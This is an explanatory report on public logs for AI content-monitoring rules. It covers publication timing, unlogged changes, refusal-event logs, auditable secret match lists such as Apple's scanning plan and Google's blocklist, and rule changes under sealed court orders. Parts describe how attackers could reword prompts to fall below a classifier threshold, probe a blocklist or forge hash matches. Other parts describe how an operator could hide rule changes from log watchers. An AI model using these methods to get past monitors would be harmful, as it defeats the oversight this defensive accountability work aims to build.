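If someone steals the operator's signing key, the operator may roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue under a new key, which could erase genuine entries. Witnesses that had cosigned the longer log would refuse the shortened one, so the operator would at least have to explain the rollback.

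### When to publish a change

Logging a change before it takes effect gives outsiders the most protection, and it can take only seconds. The company submits the entry, waits for the receipt and then activates the rule. Ojewale and colleagues describe an optional format for high-risk uses in which an approval must appear in the record before a deployment can finish.

The company could also announce a change days or weeks before it takes effect. Giving 30 days' notice of the retention change in the example would let users delete old conversations or leave the service, with little loss of safety. But if the company gave the same notice for a threshold meant to stop a new method of attack, attackers would have a month to use that method.

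Logging at the moment of change, or shortly after, is easier for engineers who have to act quickly. Abraham and Bucknall propose a version of this called component triggers, under which a provider would have to log a disclosure within a fixed period after changing a classifier, system prompt or other part of a deployed service. If that period is a week, a company can introduce a rule on Monday, withdraw it on Thursday and see whether anyone noticed before it logs anything. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, suggests intervals for a related type of record: daily for voluntary transparency, within minutes for regulated services, and within seconds where the need for accountability is greatest.

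For emergency fixes, the company could log a partial entry immediately and add the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that finds security flaws in widely used software, has tried something similar. Since July 2025, it has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor (Willis, 2025). The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the 90-day deadline for a fix, but no technical details. If the vendor releases a fix by the deadline, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline.

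Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists flaws under labels as broad as "Image Codecs" and keeps a separate table for those past their deadline, so the public can see that a fix is late without learning how to exploit the flaw. On November 3, 2026, that table listed six flaws, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

Apple made a similar promise about Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests from Apple devices. In its announcement, as quoted by ComputerBase, Apple commits to publishing the software within 90 days of logging it or once relevant updates are available, whichever comes first.

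An emergency entry for a monitoring rule could give the identifier, type, scope and category at once, with a commitment to the remaining details and a date for disclosing those details. The rule itself should expire unless the company renews it. Ojewale and colleagues provide for such temporary exceptions with "risk waiver" records, which name the person responsible and set limits on time or scope.

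An exact threshold remains useful to attackers for as long as the monitor applies it, whereas details of a software flaw lose most of their value once users install the fix. A company could therefore reasonably keep the threshold sealed until it replaces the rule, provided it publishes the description and flag rate on schedule.

### Whether published rules would help evaders

Someone who knew the threshold and could obtain the classifier's scores could reword a request until it scored just below the threshold. A careful attacker who read a description such as "now connects requests made from several accounts" would also know to change methods. Attackers can already learn some of this by sending test prompts and seeing what the service blocks. But many flags have no effect that users can see, so a detailed log could reveal things that attackers couldn't discover by testing.

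Willis answers the same objection to Project Zero's announcements by calling them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He wrote this when the trial began, so it was a prediction. The team was still publishing the announcements 15 months later, which suggests it has not found the drawbacks too great. But this is weak evidence about AI monitors, because a software vendor can remove a flaw, whereas a classifier will always miss some harmful requests.

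Commitments would hide a rule's text if each included a random string. Kamimura's format stores plain hashes of prompts, so an attacker could guess a prompt and check it against the hash. He therefore recommends limiting who can query the records and how often, which a public log can't do.

The existence of an entry can also reveal information. If criminals try a new technique on Monday and the log shows a change to the fraud monitor on Tuesday, they may guess that the company has noticed. Birkholz and colleagues describe a related leak in software logs, where the pattern of records could reveal the order in which a supplier built and released its products. Publishing entries in daily batches would make the timing less precise, but it would also delay publication.

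A company could publish a category and a flag rate while keeping the threshold secret. The public would lose very little in the worked example, because none of the calculations used the threshold. Categories can also hide repurposing, which is a harder problem. Kamimura's sample list of 11 categories ranges from child sexual abuse material to imitation of an artist's style. It has no category for political speech, but a company could file a political filter under "terrorist content" or "other". The company should therefore log the definition of each category as a rule too, and someone independent of the company should read the sealed parts.

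The objection is stronger for some rules than others, and it is not a good reason to keep the whole log private. Knowing that a company keeps flagged chats for two years hardly helps anyone avoid a flag, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already publish retention periods. Disclosure rules are more sensitive, since a person who knows what leads to a police referral can avoid saying it. The case for secrecy is strongest for exact thresholds and match lists. Letting outsiders check these without seeing them would require further cryptography.

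### Changes that nobody logs

All of this assumes that the company logs the change. The log's own proofs can't show that the company logged every change. A company can get closer to that guarantee by building the monitor to reject unlogged rules, numbering its changes, and letting outsiders compare the log with what the service does.

In an example from Google TrustFabric's *Claimant model questions*, a phone's updater verifies that a log entry does not duplicate an earlier one before it installs the update. An AI monitor could also check the log before it adopts a new rule. The company would send each new rule to the monitor with its receipt, and the monitor would hash the rule, compare the result with the log entry and verify the proof. It would also confirm that no later entry had replaced the rule. If any check failed, the monitor would keep using the previous rule, so a fault in the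 log would not leave the service unprotected.

The company also writes the software that makes these checks, so an engineer could remove them. Outsiders would need attestation to know that the checks were still there. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that its servers have no mechanism for widening privileged access while they run, such as loading additional software, and that restriction would help here. Even then, the log would miss rules that never pass through the monitor. Reviewers might begin referring more users to the police after a conversation with their manager, or the company might run a second, unlogged monitor on the same traffic.

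Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. If the company numbers every rule change and the log goes from 311 to 313, log watchers can ask for 312. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that applies this test to records of individual decisions and will not restart if a number is missing. But a change that never received a number leaves no gap. Comparing old and new hashes can also miss changes. If the company switches from version A to an unlogged version X and then back to A before the next entry, the chain of hashes looks intact.

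Outside checks can sometimes find such changes. Customers could send the same test prompts every day and look for new refusals. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may tune their systems to known tests. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, though neither would eliminate the problem.

Readers can also check the log against the totals in the company's annual report. If the log in the worked example still showed 5,000 flags a day, the report should show about 1.8 million for the year. A total of 14.6 million would mean that someone had raised the rate to 40,000 a day without logging the change. To catch an unlogged increase in the retention period, an auditor would have to check the age of the stored records.

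### Logs of single decisions

A log of rule changes might gain ten entries a day and contain no information about users, so it can be public. Some recent work concerns a different type of log, which records what a system decided about each request. That log would gain millions of entries a day and generally should not be public, because the times and session numbers could reveal someone's habits even with the text removed.

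Kamimura's proposal, an individual IETF draft from August 2026 and not a standard, uses SCITT to record refusals by systems that generate text or images. The system must log an "attempt" before any safety check begins, so it can't wait to see the result and then record only the requests that make it look good. It must later log exactly one outcome for that attempt: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. An auditor can then check that

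attempts = refusals + answers + errors.

Kamimura calls this the completeness invariant, but it covers only attempts that reached the log. If the system never logs a request, that request is missing from both sides of the equation and the totals still match. Kamimura acknowledges that the check can't detect this and leaves prevention to other methods, such as attestation. An optional field identifies the content policy the system applied, which could link each refusal to an entry in a log of rule changes.

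Beshane's prototype strengthens that link by hashing the exact text of the policy that the software evaluates and including the hash in the record of each decision. The program calling the software therefore can't attach the name of a different policy. The user or application receives a signed receipt. If the record later disappears, whoever holds the receipt can challenge the operator to produce the record.

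The main cost comes from making sure that a record survives a crash. A computer usually holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, and a failure in that interval can erase the data. Beshane measured both options on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
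| Signed receipt before the record is safely on disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed receipt after the record is safely on disk | 16.0 ms | About 242 |

A chatbot user would not notice a delay of 16 milliseconds, but the limit of 242 requests per second could matter. The service in the worked example averages 116 conversations per second. With three exchanges in each, it would need to save 347 records per second, more than the prototype could. Adding worker threads didn't help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. For a log of rule changes, a 16-millisecond delay would be trivial.

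Beshane produced these figures alone, on one computer, with a single simple policy that matches text patterns. He rebuilt the system after the released code for an earlier version failed to reproduce its published performance. He cautions that the new system does not prove that a model ran correctly, or stop someone from bypassing the policy check. An operator could also restore an older copy of the records or show different versions of them to different people (a split view).

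Together, the two kinds of log could expose some unlogged rules. If a user's receipt, signed by the company, contained the hash of a policy missing from the public log, the receipt would show that the company had applied a rule it never logged. This would work only if the company issued such receipts, including for flags it currently keeps from the user.

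## Match lists that stay secret but can be checked

A company can't publish a match list of child abuse images in full, as it can a retention period, because anyone who knew which fingerprints were on the list could avoid those pictures or alter them until they no longer matched. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, describes another danger in *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, on his blog Educated Guesswork. An attacker could make harmless pictures with the same fingerprints as listed ones and send them to someone, who would then come under investigation.

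Secrecy also makes a match list easier to repurpose, because outsiders can't see what someone has added. The designs below try to keep a list secret while letting outsiders check where its entries came from and whether everyone's content is matched against the same list. They were designed for phones, photo storage and messaging, not for AI services.

### Apple's plan for iCloud photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a list of known child abuse images. Apple (2021) reviewed the system's security risks and listed requirements for it, two of which would suit any log of monitoring rules. "Database update transparency" meant that nobody could secretly change the list. "Universality" meant that nobody could give particular accounts a different list or different matching software, which would be the same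 problem as a split view.

Apple could not inspect the images behind the list. It said that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was the only non-governmental organization in the United States that could legally possess them, so Apple would receive only fingerprints. It therefore assumed that some entries might be wrong because a child safety organization had made a mistake or been coerced.

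Its main safeguard was to use only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two organizations operating under different governments. If an American organization submitted fingerprints of pictures 1 to 4 and a British one submitted those of pictures 3 to 6, only the fingerprints of 3 and 4 would reach the phones. If a government forced the organization in its country to add a picture of a protest banner, phones would not check for it unless an organization abroad added the same picture. The drawback is that phones would miss any real abuse image known to only one organization.

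The operating system would include the list in encrypted form, and Apple distributes the same signed system to all users worldwide. For each version, Apple promised to publish the root hash of the encrypted list in a support article, along with the number of matches needed before it could examine an account. Users could look up both values on their phones and compare them with the article.

An auditor could also check that the list contained only entries the organizations had in common. Each organization would vouch for the set of fingerprints it had sent. In a secure room on its campus, Apple would prove to the auditor that it had combined and encrypted the sets correctly. The auditor would not need to see images or raw fingerprints. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that, according to an internal memo, Apple would have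 an independent auditor review the system.

Like any bare hash, the root hash would have shown that the list had changed between versions, but not what Apple had added. Apple could also have edited the support article, which lacked the protections of a transparency log. If Apple had falsified the entry for an old version, people whose phones still ran that version could have found out by checking.

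### How Apple chose a threshold of 30

The matching took place partly on the phone and partly on Apple's servers:

1. Apple encrypts, or "blinds", each fingerprint with a secret key and stores the result in a table, at a position that depends on the original fingerprint. It fills unused positions with random values, so the table doesn't reveal which positions are empty.
2. The phone computes a photo's fingerprint, looks up the corresponding position and produces an encrypted voucher, which it uploads with the photo. Neither the phone nor its owner can find out whether the photo matched.
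3. Apple's server can open a voucher's outer layer only if the photo's fingerprint matches the one in the table.
4. Each opened voucher contains one share of a key specific to that phone. With enough shares, the server can rebuild the key and see small versions of the matching photos.
5. The server compares these with the list again, using a second type of fingerprint. If they still match, an employee looks at them and, if they show child abuse, disables the account and reports it.

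Phones would also send some fake vouchers that open like real matches, so that Apple could not count an account's matches before the total reached the threshold.

Apple tested its fingerprinting method, NeuralHash, on 100 million photos that did not show child abuse, and 3 of them wrongly matched the list. To be safe, Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

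At the assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photos would contain 0.1 false matches on average, so a threshold of one match would wrongly expose about one such account in ten. Apple wanted the chance of wrongly exposing any given account to be below one in a trillion, and it expected to start with a threshold of 30. Rescorla notes that these figures imply a maximum library size but doesn't calculate it. If false matches are independent, so that their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the maximum is about six million photos. This is consistent with Apple's statement that it had assumed a library larger than any real one.

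These odds cover only accidental matches. In *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Rescorla points out that they don't apply if an attacker deliberately creates harmless pictures that match. Apple's defense was the second fingerprint, but he argues that it would work only if Apple kept the method secret, since an attacker could otherwise make pictures that matched both fingerprints.

Publishing the threshold would have given evaders limited help, because they would have known that 30 matches exposed an account but not which of their own pictures counted toward the total.

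### What the root hash could not show

Rescorla accepts the general logic of Apple's scheme, in which auditors check the list, users check that their phones have the same list, and researchers check the code that computes the hash. But he doubts that the scheme would provide much assurance in practice.

Two governments could agree to put each other's political images on their lists. They could do this once or through a standing arrangement such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The audit would pass, because it would prove only that organizations in two countries had supplied each image. The rule would still obstruct a government without a willing partner.

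Apple could also treat countries differently even if every phone showed the same root hash. It could put the entries each government wanted on one global list and sort the matches on its servers, for example by using the second fingerprint to compare an account's photos with a national list.

Researchers can inspect the code that Apple distributes, but that doesn't show which code a particular phone is running, and a compromised phone can display whatever hash its owner expects to see. Altered software could also read different parts of the list in different countries. Rescorla adds that most of the iPhone's code is closed and that Apple had not published NeuralHash, which researchers would need to verify the system.

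Apple had answers to some of this. Its reviewers would look for child abuse, not for a match with the list, so they would report a banner on the list only if someone also told them to report banners. Apple promised to refuse any such request. That promise mattered a great deal because no hash or audit could show the reviewers' instructions.

More than 90 civil society groups, including the Open Technology Institute, urged Apple to abandon its plans, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, so the root hashes and audits were never tested in real use.

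An AI company would start from a weaker position than Apple because its match list sits on its own servers. Users have no copy to hash, and all the sorting that Rescorla worried about could happen where they can't see it. Publishing a root hash would achieve little without a way to show that the matching used the published list.

In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson proposed that the holder of a list build a Merkle tree from its images and publish the root. Every query would be cryptographically bound to that root, so it would fail if the list had changed. An outside party would audit the images. They acknowledge that the law currently obstructs such an audit but believe this would be relatively easy to fix. They offer the idea as a proof of principle and don't specify a protocol.

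Binding a participant to one list needs special cryptography, because a standard private matching protocol, even one that is secure against a cheating participant, lets that participant use a different list in each session. *PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues) describes this weakness, gives Apple's protocol as an example of where it matters, and presents a way to match sets that the parties have committed to.

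### A blocklist with its own log

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a working log of what a monitor flags. The team, all at Google, designed a way for a phone to recognize known harmful files or links without revealing the user's content to the company or the company's list to the user. The phone blocks the item or warns the user but reports nothing.

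The design divides the work between curators and an enforcer. Curators, such as child safety charities or security firms, decide which items are harmful. The enforcer, typically the company, combines their lists and runs the service. The main version works like this:

1. A curator computes the SHA-256 hash *h* of each harmful item and signs it. The enforcer receives the hash and the signature, but not the item.
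2. The enforcer chooses which hashes to act on. It might require several curators to agree, for example. It raises each hash to a secret power *B* and derives two values from the result: a blinded entry, *C* = H(*h*ᴮ || "id"), and an encryption key, *K* = H_key(*h*ᴮ || "key"). It encrypts the curators' signatures with *K*.
3. It hashes the full table of blinded entries and encrypted signatures, then appends this database hash to a Merkle tree. It signs a checkpoint with the tree's root, size and time. Witnesses can cosign the checkpoint, or the enforcer can post it on a public bulletin board.
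4. The phone downloads the table, checks the signatures on the checkpoint and recomputes the database hash. It also verifies a proof that this hash is the latest entry in the tree. If any check fails, the phone rejects the table.
5. To look up a photo, the phone needs *h*ᴮ, but it doesn't have *B* and mustn't reveal *h*. It picks a random number *A* and sends *h*ᴬ. The enforcer raises this to the power *B* and returns it. The phone then removes *A* by raising the reply to the power 1/*A*, which leaves *h*ᴮ.
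6. The phone computes *C* and searches the table. If it finds *C*, it derives *K*, decrypts the curators' signatures and verifies them. It treats the photo as harmless if any signature is invalid.

To illustrate the exchange in step 5 with small numbers, suppose that all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and that *h* = 4, *A* = 3 and *B* = 5. The phone computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to the enforcer. The enforcer raises 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3, and sends back 3. In this system, raising a number to the fourth power undoes raising it to the third, so the phone computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12, the same remainder as 4⁵ and the value the phone needed. The enforcer saw only the 18, which could have come from a different photo and a different *A*. The real system uses an elliptic curve, where nobody can feasibly work backward to *B*.

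Compared with Apple's plan, this design adds evidence of who put an item on the list. The phone won't block anything without valid curator signatures, so the enforcer can't secretly add an entry unless it is also a trusted curator or has a curator's help. A user who distrusts a particular curator, such as a government or company, could have the phone ignore that curator's entries.

The phone also decides whether there is a match, which removes Apple's server stage, where Rescorla feared that matches could be sorted by country. However, in the steps as described, the enforcer never proves that it used the same *B* for every phone. It could fill one global table with entries made under two secret powers, then use the first to answer phones in one country and the second to answer all others. The database hash would be identical everywhere, yet some entries would affect only one country. An auditor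 with access to the underlying items could find the extra entries by rebuilding the table, and attaching a standard cryptographic proof to each reply would prevent this.

Thomas and colleagues also compared eight earlier proposals, including Apple's, with their own principles. They judged that none proved where entries came from, that enforcement was consistent, or that the list could be audited. The last two judgments seem harsh on Apple. The comparison cites Apple's technical summary, but Apple's security review promised published root hashes and audits, although users would have had to compare the hashes themselves.

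### Appeals and two classes of auditor

If the phone blocks a lawful photograph of a demonstration, the user can publish the photo with the decrypted curator signatures, and anyone can verify that those curators listed exactly that file. The curators can't deny it, since nobody else could have produced their signatures. But this reveals that the user had the photo, which may be dangerous in the places where such a list is most likely to be abused. Thomas and colleagues suggest going through a journalist or a court that can conceal the user's identity.

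The design calls the people who handle such complaints unprivileged auditors. They need only public information and can be judges, reporters or any other member of the public. They can also collect checkpoints from the witnesses and ask the enforcer for consistency proofs between those checkpoints. An auditor can use the timestamps to see how often the list changes and so detect an oscillation attack.

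Privileged auditors can see the harmful items. They obtain the table behind each database hash, recompute the hash, and check that every blinded entry corresponds to a real item with valid signatures. They can then judge whether the items belong in the stated category, which no cryptographic check can establish. Thomas and colleagues don't recommend who should fill this role. For child abuse images, there may be very few candidates, because few organizations can lawfully hold such images.

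Curators must also be able to withdraw entries. A hacked website may be clean a week later, but its old signature would still verify. In the design, signatures therefore expire or curators regularly change their keys, and the phone ignores any signature that is out of date. The team expects it to be difficult to coordinate this among many curators.

Some of this would be easy to adapt to a chatbot. Anthropic already notifies users when an image they upload matches its database of known abuse material, and it could include the curators' signatures and a reference to the logged version of the list in the notice. An AI company also receives the image itself, so it wouldn't need the private lookup in step 5. But users can't contest a match they don't know about, so the appeal process would fail for silent flags, which a match list repurposed for political surveillance would probably use.

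### Storage and speed

With one curator, each entry takes about 98 bytes, so a list of 50,000 entries needs 4.9 MB and a list of a million needs 98 MB. Each additional curator's signature adds 64 bytes per entry. If every entry needed two curators, as Apple's rule on jurisdictions would require, a million entries would take 162 MB.

For phones without enough room, Thomas and colleagues describe a second version that leaves the list on the server. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The phone retrieves a small part of the list, and the server can't tell which part. The team measured both versions on a Pixel 6 Pro phone and a 96-core server:

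| | List on the phone | List on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage on the phone, one million entries | 98 MB | None |
| Phone computing time per lookup | About 0.17 ms | About 5.7 ms |
| Server computing time per lookup | 0.076 ms | 1,400 ms with about 870,000 entries |
| Data the phone sends | 32 bytes | About 93 KB |
| Data the server returns | 32 bytes | About 10 KB |

The figures exclude network delay, which would account for most of the wait in the first version. The phone's part of that lookup took less than a millisecond, even on a Pixel 2 XL from 2017. The second version is far more expensive for the company, and an attacker could overload the server with worthless requests. Thomas and colleagues consider it too expensive to be practical in the near term.

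An AI company could keep the list on its servers and match images in the ordinary way, so table size and lookup time would not be much of an obstacle. Its additional work would be collecting curators' signatures, hashing the table after each update and logging the hash.

### What the blocklist design leaves open

SHA-256 is the design's largest practical weakness. Unlike a perceptual hash, it stops matching after a one-pixel edit, so anyone can get a listed image past the phone's check in seconds. Thomas and colleagues accepted this weakness because researchers have repeatedly created false matches for perceptual hashes, and creating them for SHA-256 isn't feasible.

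Apple used perceptual hashes instead and relied on its threshold, second fingerprint and human reviewers to catch false matches. An AI company that uses perceptual hashes would need similar safeguards, and log entries for each.

Users can also test the list by submitting files and seeing which ones the phone blocks. The enforcer has to limit the rate of lookups, or someone with a large collection of candidate files could work out much of the list. People who modify their phone's software can skip the check, and the design isn't meant to stop them.

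The system's protection against censorship depends mostly on whether bad entries are removed after someone finds them. The team assumes that users will report these entries and that courts, journalists or public pressure will make the enforcer and curators remove them. If that doesn't happen, the team says, the system carries significant risks of censorship. A government could also compel a company to turn the system on for everyone. The signatures might even harm users, because proof of a blocked item stored on a phone could incriminate its owner if police force them to unlock it.

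For these reasons, Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should deploy their protocols. They also warn against treating the protocols as a first step toward scanning for unknown material or reporting users automatically, since either would violate the principles behind the design.

### Proving that an item is not on the list

The blocklist log lets a user prove that a particular item is on the list, but critics of secret lists often want proof that an item is not on it. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) developed methods for this and two related checks, which the general public could carry out. They divide the criticism of Apple's plan into distrust of the list and distrust of the software, and state that technology alone can't fully resolve either.

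One method publicly certifies that outside groups have approved the list. Apple would have proved the source of its entries to an auditor in a room on its campus, and Rescorla wondered why it didn't offer a proof that anyone could verify. Public certification would remove the need to trust that auditor, but it wouldn't prevent the approving groups from colluding, so its value depends on who they are. A child safety charity and a civil liberties organization would be a more convincing pair than two police-funded agencies, if the law allowed both to examine the material.

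A company can also prove that a specific lawful item is not on its list. The position of each entry in a table like Apple's depends on the entry's fingerprint, which suggests a simple way to do this. Suppose, with the small numbers used above, that the secret power is 5 and a famous protest photograph has the fingerprint 4. The company publishes the photograph's blinded value, 12, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the company used its usual secret power but doesn't reveal that power. Anyone can then check the photograph's position in the table. If it holds a 9 instead of a 12, the photograph isn't on the list.

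A news agency could request such proofs for its best-known pictures of demonstrations, and a religious group could request them for its symbols. The company would have to renew the proofs whenever it changed the list. It could include them in the log entry for each new version, so that a missing proof would serve as a warning.

The proofs would cover only the pictures that someone thought to ask about. If a government wanted to find out who was sharing a leaked document, nobody outside the leak could request a proof for that document in time. A cropped copy of a cleared photograph might also have a different fingerprint, which could be on the list. The company couldn't answer every request, because failing to produce a proof would reveal that the item was listed. Someone would first have to decide which items were plainly lawful.

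The remaining method guarantees that users eventually receive notice if one of their items falsely matched. Apple's plan aimed to keep users from learning which of their photos the system had flagged, so someone whose family pictures reached a reviewer might never have found out. The delay protects the list, since immediate notices would let people test pictures against it one by one. Outsiders could also use the notices to check the company's published error rate.

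If someone has put a protest banner on the list, the software will count a photo of that banner as a correct match. Notices would expose this kind of repurposing only if the rule defined a false match as any picture outside the stated category, and if someone other than the company decided which pictures those were.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing systems for private matching. These systems keep the list secret from users, so an AI company could in principle use the same checks without publishing its fingerprints.

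### Why lists are easier to check than classifiers

All of these methods depend on the list being a finite set of separate items. Each item has a source, a curator can sign it, and it is either on the list or not. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated analysis of images and other media, notes that matching considers only content already in a reference database and that its decisions are relatively easy to explain. Those decisions can still be wrong, because matching ignores the setting in which a picture appears. The same report observes that an objectionable picture may have real value in journalism or human rights work.

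Part of a matching system can still be built with machine learning. Apple stressed that NeuralHash was not a classifier and had not been trained on abuse images, but Rescorla explains that machine learning was used to make it. If a company replaced its fingerprinting model, different photos could match even if the original images behind the list stayed the same. A log would therefore need to include the threshold and hashes of both the list and the fingerprinting software. Apple planned to keep all three fixed within each version of its operating system.

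A classifier for weapons questions or threats doesn't work from a list of items. Its developer can commit to the classifier file, but no curator can sign the things it flags, because most of them don't exist until a user types them. Thomas and colleagues restrict their design to known content for a similar reason. Finding new harmful material usually requires machine learning or human review, which need either direct access to what people write or extra safeguards against false alarms.

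Match lists and text classifiers also differ in scale. A privileged auditor checking one image per second could review a list of a million images in less than 12 days. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, including nonsensical ones. An auditor can therefore test only a tiny sample of what a text classifier might flag, and the classifier can contain hidden behavior that the sample misses. A company could prove that a particular speech by an opposition politician scored below the threshold, but the proof would not cover the same speech with one sentence changed.

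## Rules changed under secret legal orders

A company can choose to keep a threshold or a match list secret, but a court can also order it to stay silent. American judges often seal orders that require technology companies to hand over user data, temporarily hiding them from the public. They also issue gag orders, which forbid a company to tell the user. If a secret order made an AI company change a monitoring rule, publishing an accurate log entry might be illegal.

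This secrecy is meant to keep suspects from learning of an investigation and deleting messages or moving to another service. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes the problems it causes, drawing on the writings of Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests. Courts forget to unseal orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. The user can't appeal an order they don't know about, and the company saves money by cooperating. Neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance there is.

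Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, listing facts such as the type of data, the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic version that uses an append-only public ledger.

### Commitments to sealed court orders

Suppose an agency wants one suspect's emails. Under the protocol:

1. The judge approves the request and posts a commitment to the order, along with the date on which the seal expires.
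2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order to which a judge has committed.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment. It then hands over the emails and posts a commitment to what it sent, with a proof that this complies with the order.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check the order against it.

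In 2016, authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to keep a wiretap running for about a year. Under this protocol, a forged order would have lacked a judge's commitment, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

A proof that points to a particular order can reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one. Frankle and colleagues tested the proofs and the joint statistics described below on a computer with 16 processor cores:

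| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one named order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | 338 ms on the longest messages |
| Adding up one figure from each of 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

These delays hardly matter for court orders, which often take hours or days to process.

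The courts can also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Each judge splits their figure into random pieces that add up to it and sends one piece to each of the 12 federal circuit courts of appeals. With three courts instead of 12, a judge who issued 7 orders might send 20, −31 and 18, while a judge who issued 4 might send 9, 2 and −7. Each court adds up the pieces it received, which gives 29, −29 and 11, and these sums add up to 11, the total number of orders. Both judges' figures stay private as long as at least one court keeps its pieces secret.

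Other questions take longer to answer, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data. Large tests of this kind took tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

AI companies could use the same method to publish the combined number of secret orders that had changed their monitoring rules. But each company's figure is easier to work out when few take part. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

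The protocol assumes that judges follow the rules, although they may forget to unseal orders. Agencies and companies may cheat, but Frankle and colleagues mostly assume that the log entries match what happened. If an agency logs one request and sends another, the company can report it to the judge, and the agency can likewise report the company. If the two collude, they can log nothing, and the remaining safeguard is that a judge may later see the data as evidence and ask for the paperwork.

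The proofs also need a set of public keys, and anyone who kept the random numbers used to make those keys could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the keys together, so that one honest participant would be enough to prevent this.

### An official between the agency and the company

*SAMPL* (Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2019) argues that companies may be too afraid of retaliation to report an agency. It cites a finding by the US Justice Department's Inspector General that phone company employees gave the FBI customer records in response to spoken and emailed requests, without legal process. Its system therefore sends every request and reply through an independent "Enforcer", and it suggests that the same Inspector General's office fill this role.

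In their example, an email user encrypts each message with a key shared with the company, but leaves the date readable. The company hashes each batch of messages into a Merkle tree, and the user signs the root. When an agency requests emails, the Enforcer checks that the account and dates fall within the court's order. When the company replies, the Enforcer checks each email's date and verifies that the email belongs to a batch the user signed. The Enforcer knows the user only by pseudonyms and can't read the messages. After the Enforcer approves the reply, the company gives the agency the decryption key.

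Each step leaves a signed record on a blockchain. When a seal expires, a group such as the American Civil Liberties Union can ask the judge for the keys to the order and contact the person it concerned.

Panwar and colleagues criticize Frankle and colleagues' earlier protocol because its proofs show only that an agency knows what the court ordered, not that it complied. This is slightly unfair, because one of those proofs can show that the email address in the request is the one the judge approved. But none of the proofs Frankle and colleagues built checks how much data the company sent, and the Enforcer does check this.

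SAMPL assumes that the judge and the Enforcer are honest, and that the agency and the company never deal directly. The Inspector General's finding is also evidence against the last assumption, since the FBI got those records by asking employees directly.

The design also suits orders about named accounts better than orders to change a monitor. If a court told an AI company to flag everyone who discussed a leaked document, the order would name no account. The Enforcer would have to read the conversations or rerun the classifier to find out whether the company had flagged too much.

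### When the law itself is secret

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) considers a harder case, in which the public can't read the law that officials apply. One example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. Goldwasser and Park use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that recorded actions are consistent with decisions the public can't see. They report that the scheme could run on the Ethereum blockchain.

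A commitment on a public ledger is dated, so officials can't write a rule after the event and claim that it was in force all along. But someone still has to record the law and the actions honestly. A valid proof also doesn't make the law acceptable, since a government could prove perfect compliance with a secret rule that let it monitor the opposition.

### A secret order to an AI company

Suppose that on June 1 a judge orders a chatbot company to flag conversations about a leaked government report and send them to an agency. The order forbids the company to reveal it for a year. The company has to change what its monitor flags and who receives the flags, so it would normally log two entries. What it could lawfully post depends on the country and the wording of the order, but the main options are:

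| Possible entry | What readers learn on June 1 | Legal risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | The topic and the recipient | Breaks the gag order |
| "Required by law, details sealed" | The company has received an order | Breaks a gag order that covers the order's existence |
| Commitment with no label | Some rule may have changed | Lower, if such entries are routine |
| Judge's own commitment, with an expiry date | A judge has issued some order | Low, because the court decides what to release |
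| No entry | Nothing | None under the gag order |

Commitments with no label would be safest if the company posted the same number of them every day. It could post five, for example, and commit to blank text for any it didn't need. Nobody could then distinguish June 1 from any other day. To be sure this was lawful, the company would want the court's permission in advance.

If the company edits an existing policy without logging the change, the next ordinary entry for that policy will break its chain of hashes and expose the omission. The company could avoid this by putting the new category in a separate monitor that it never logs. A gag order could therefore push a company toward the arrangement that log watchers are least able to detect.

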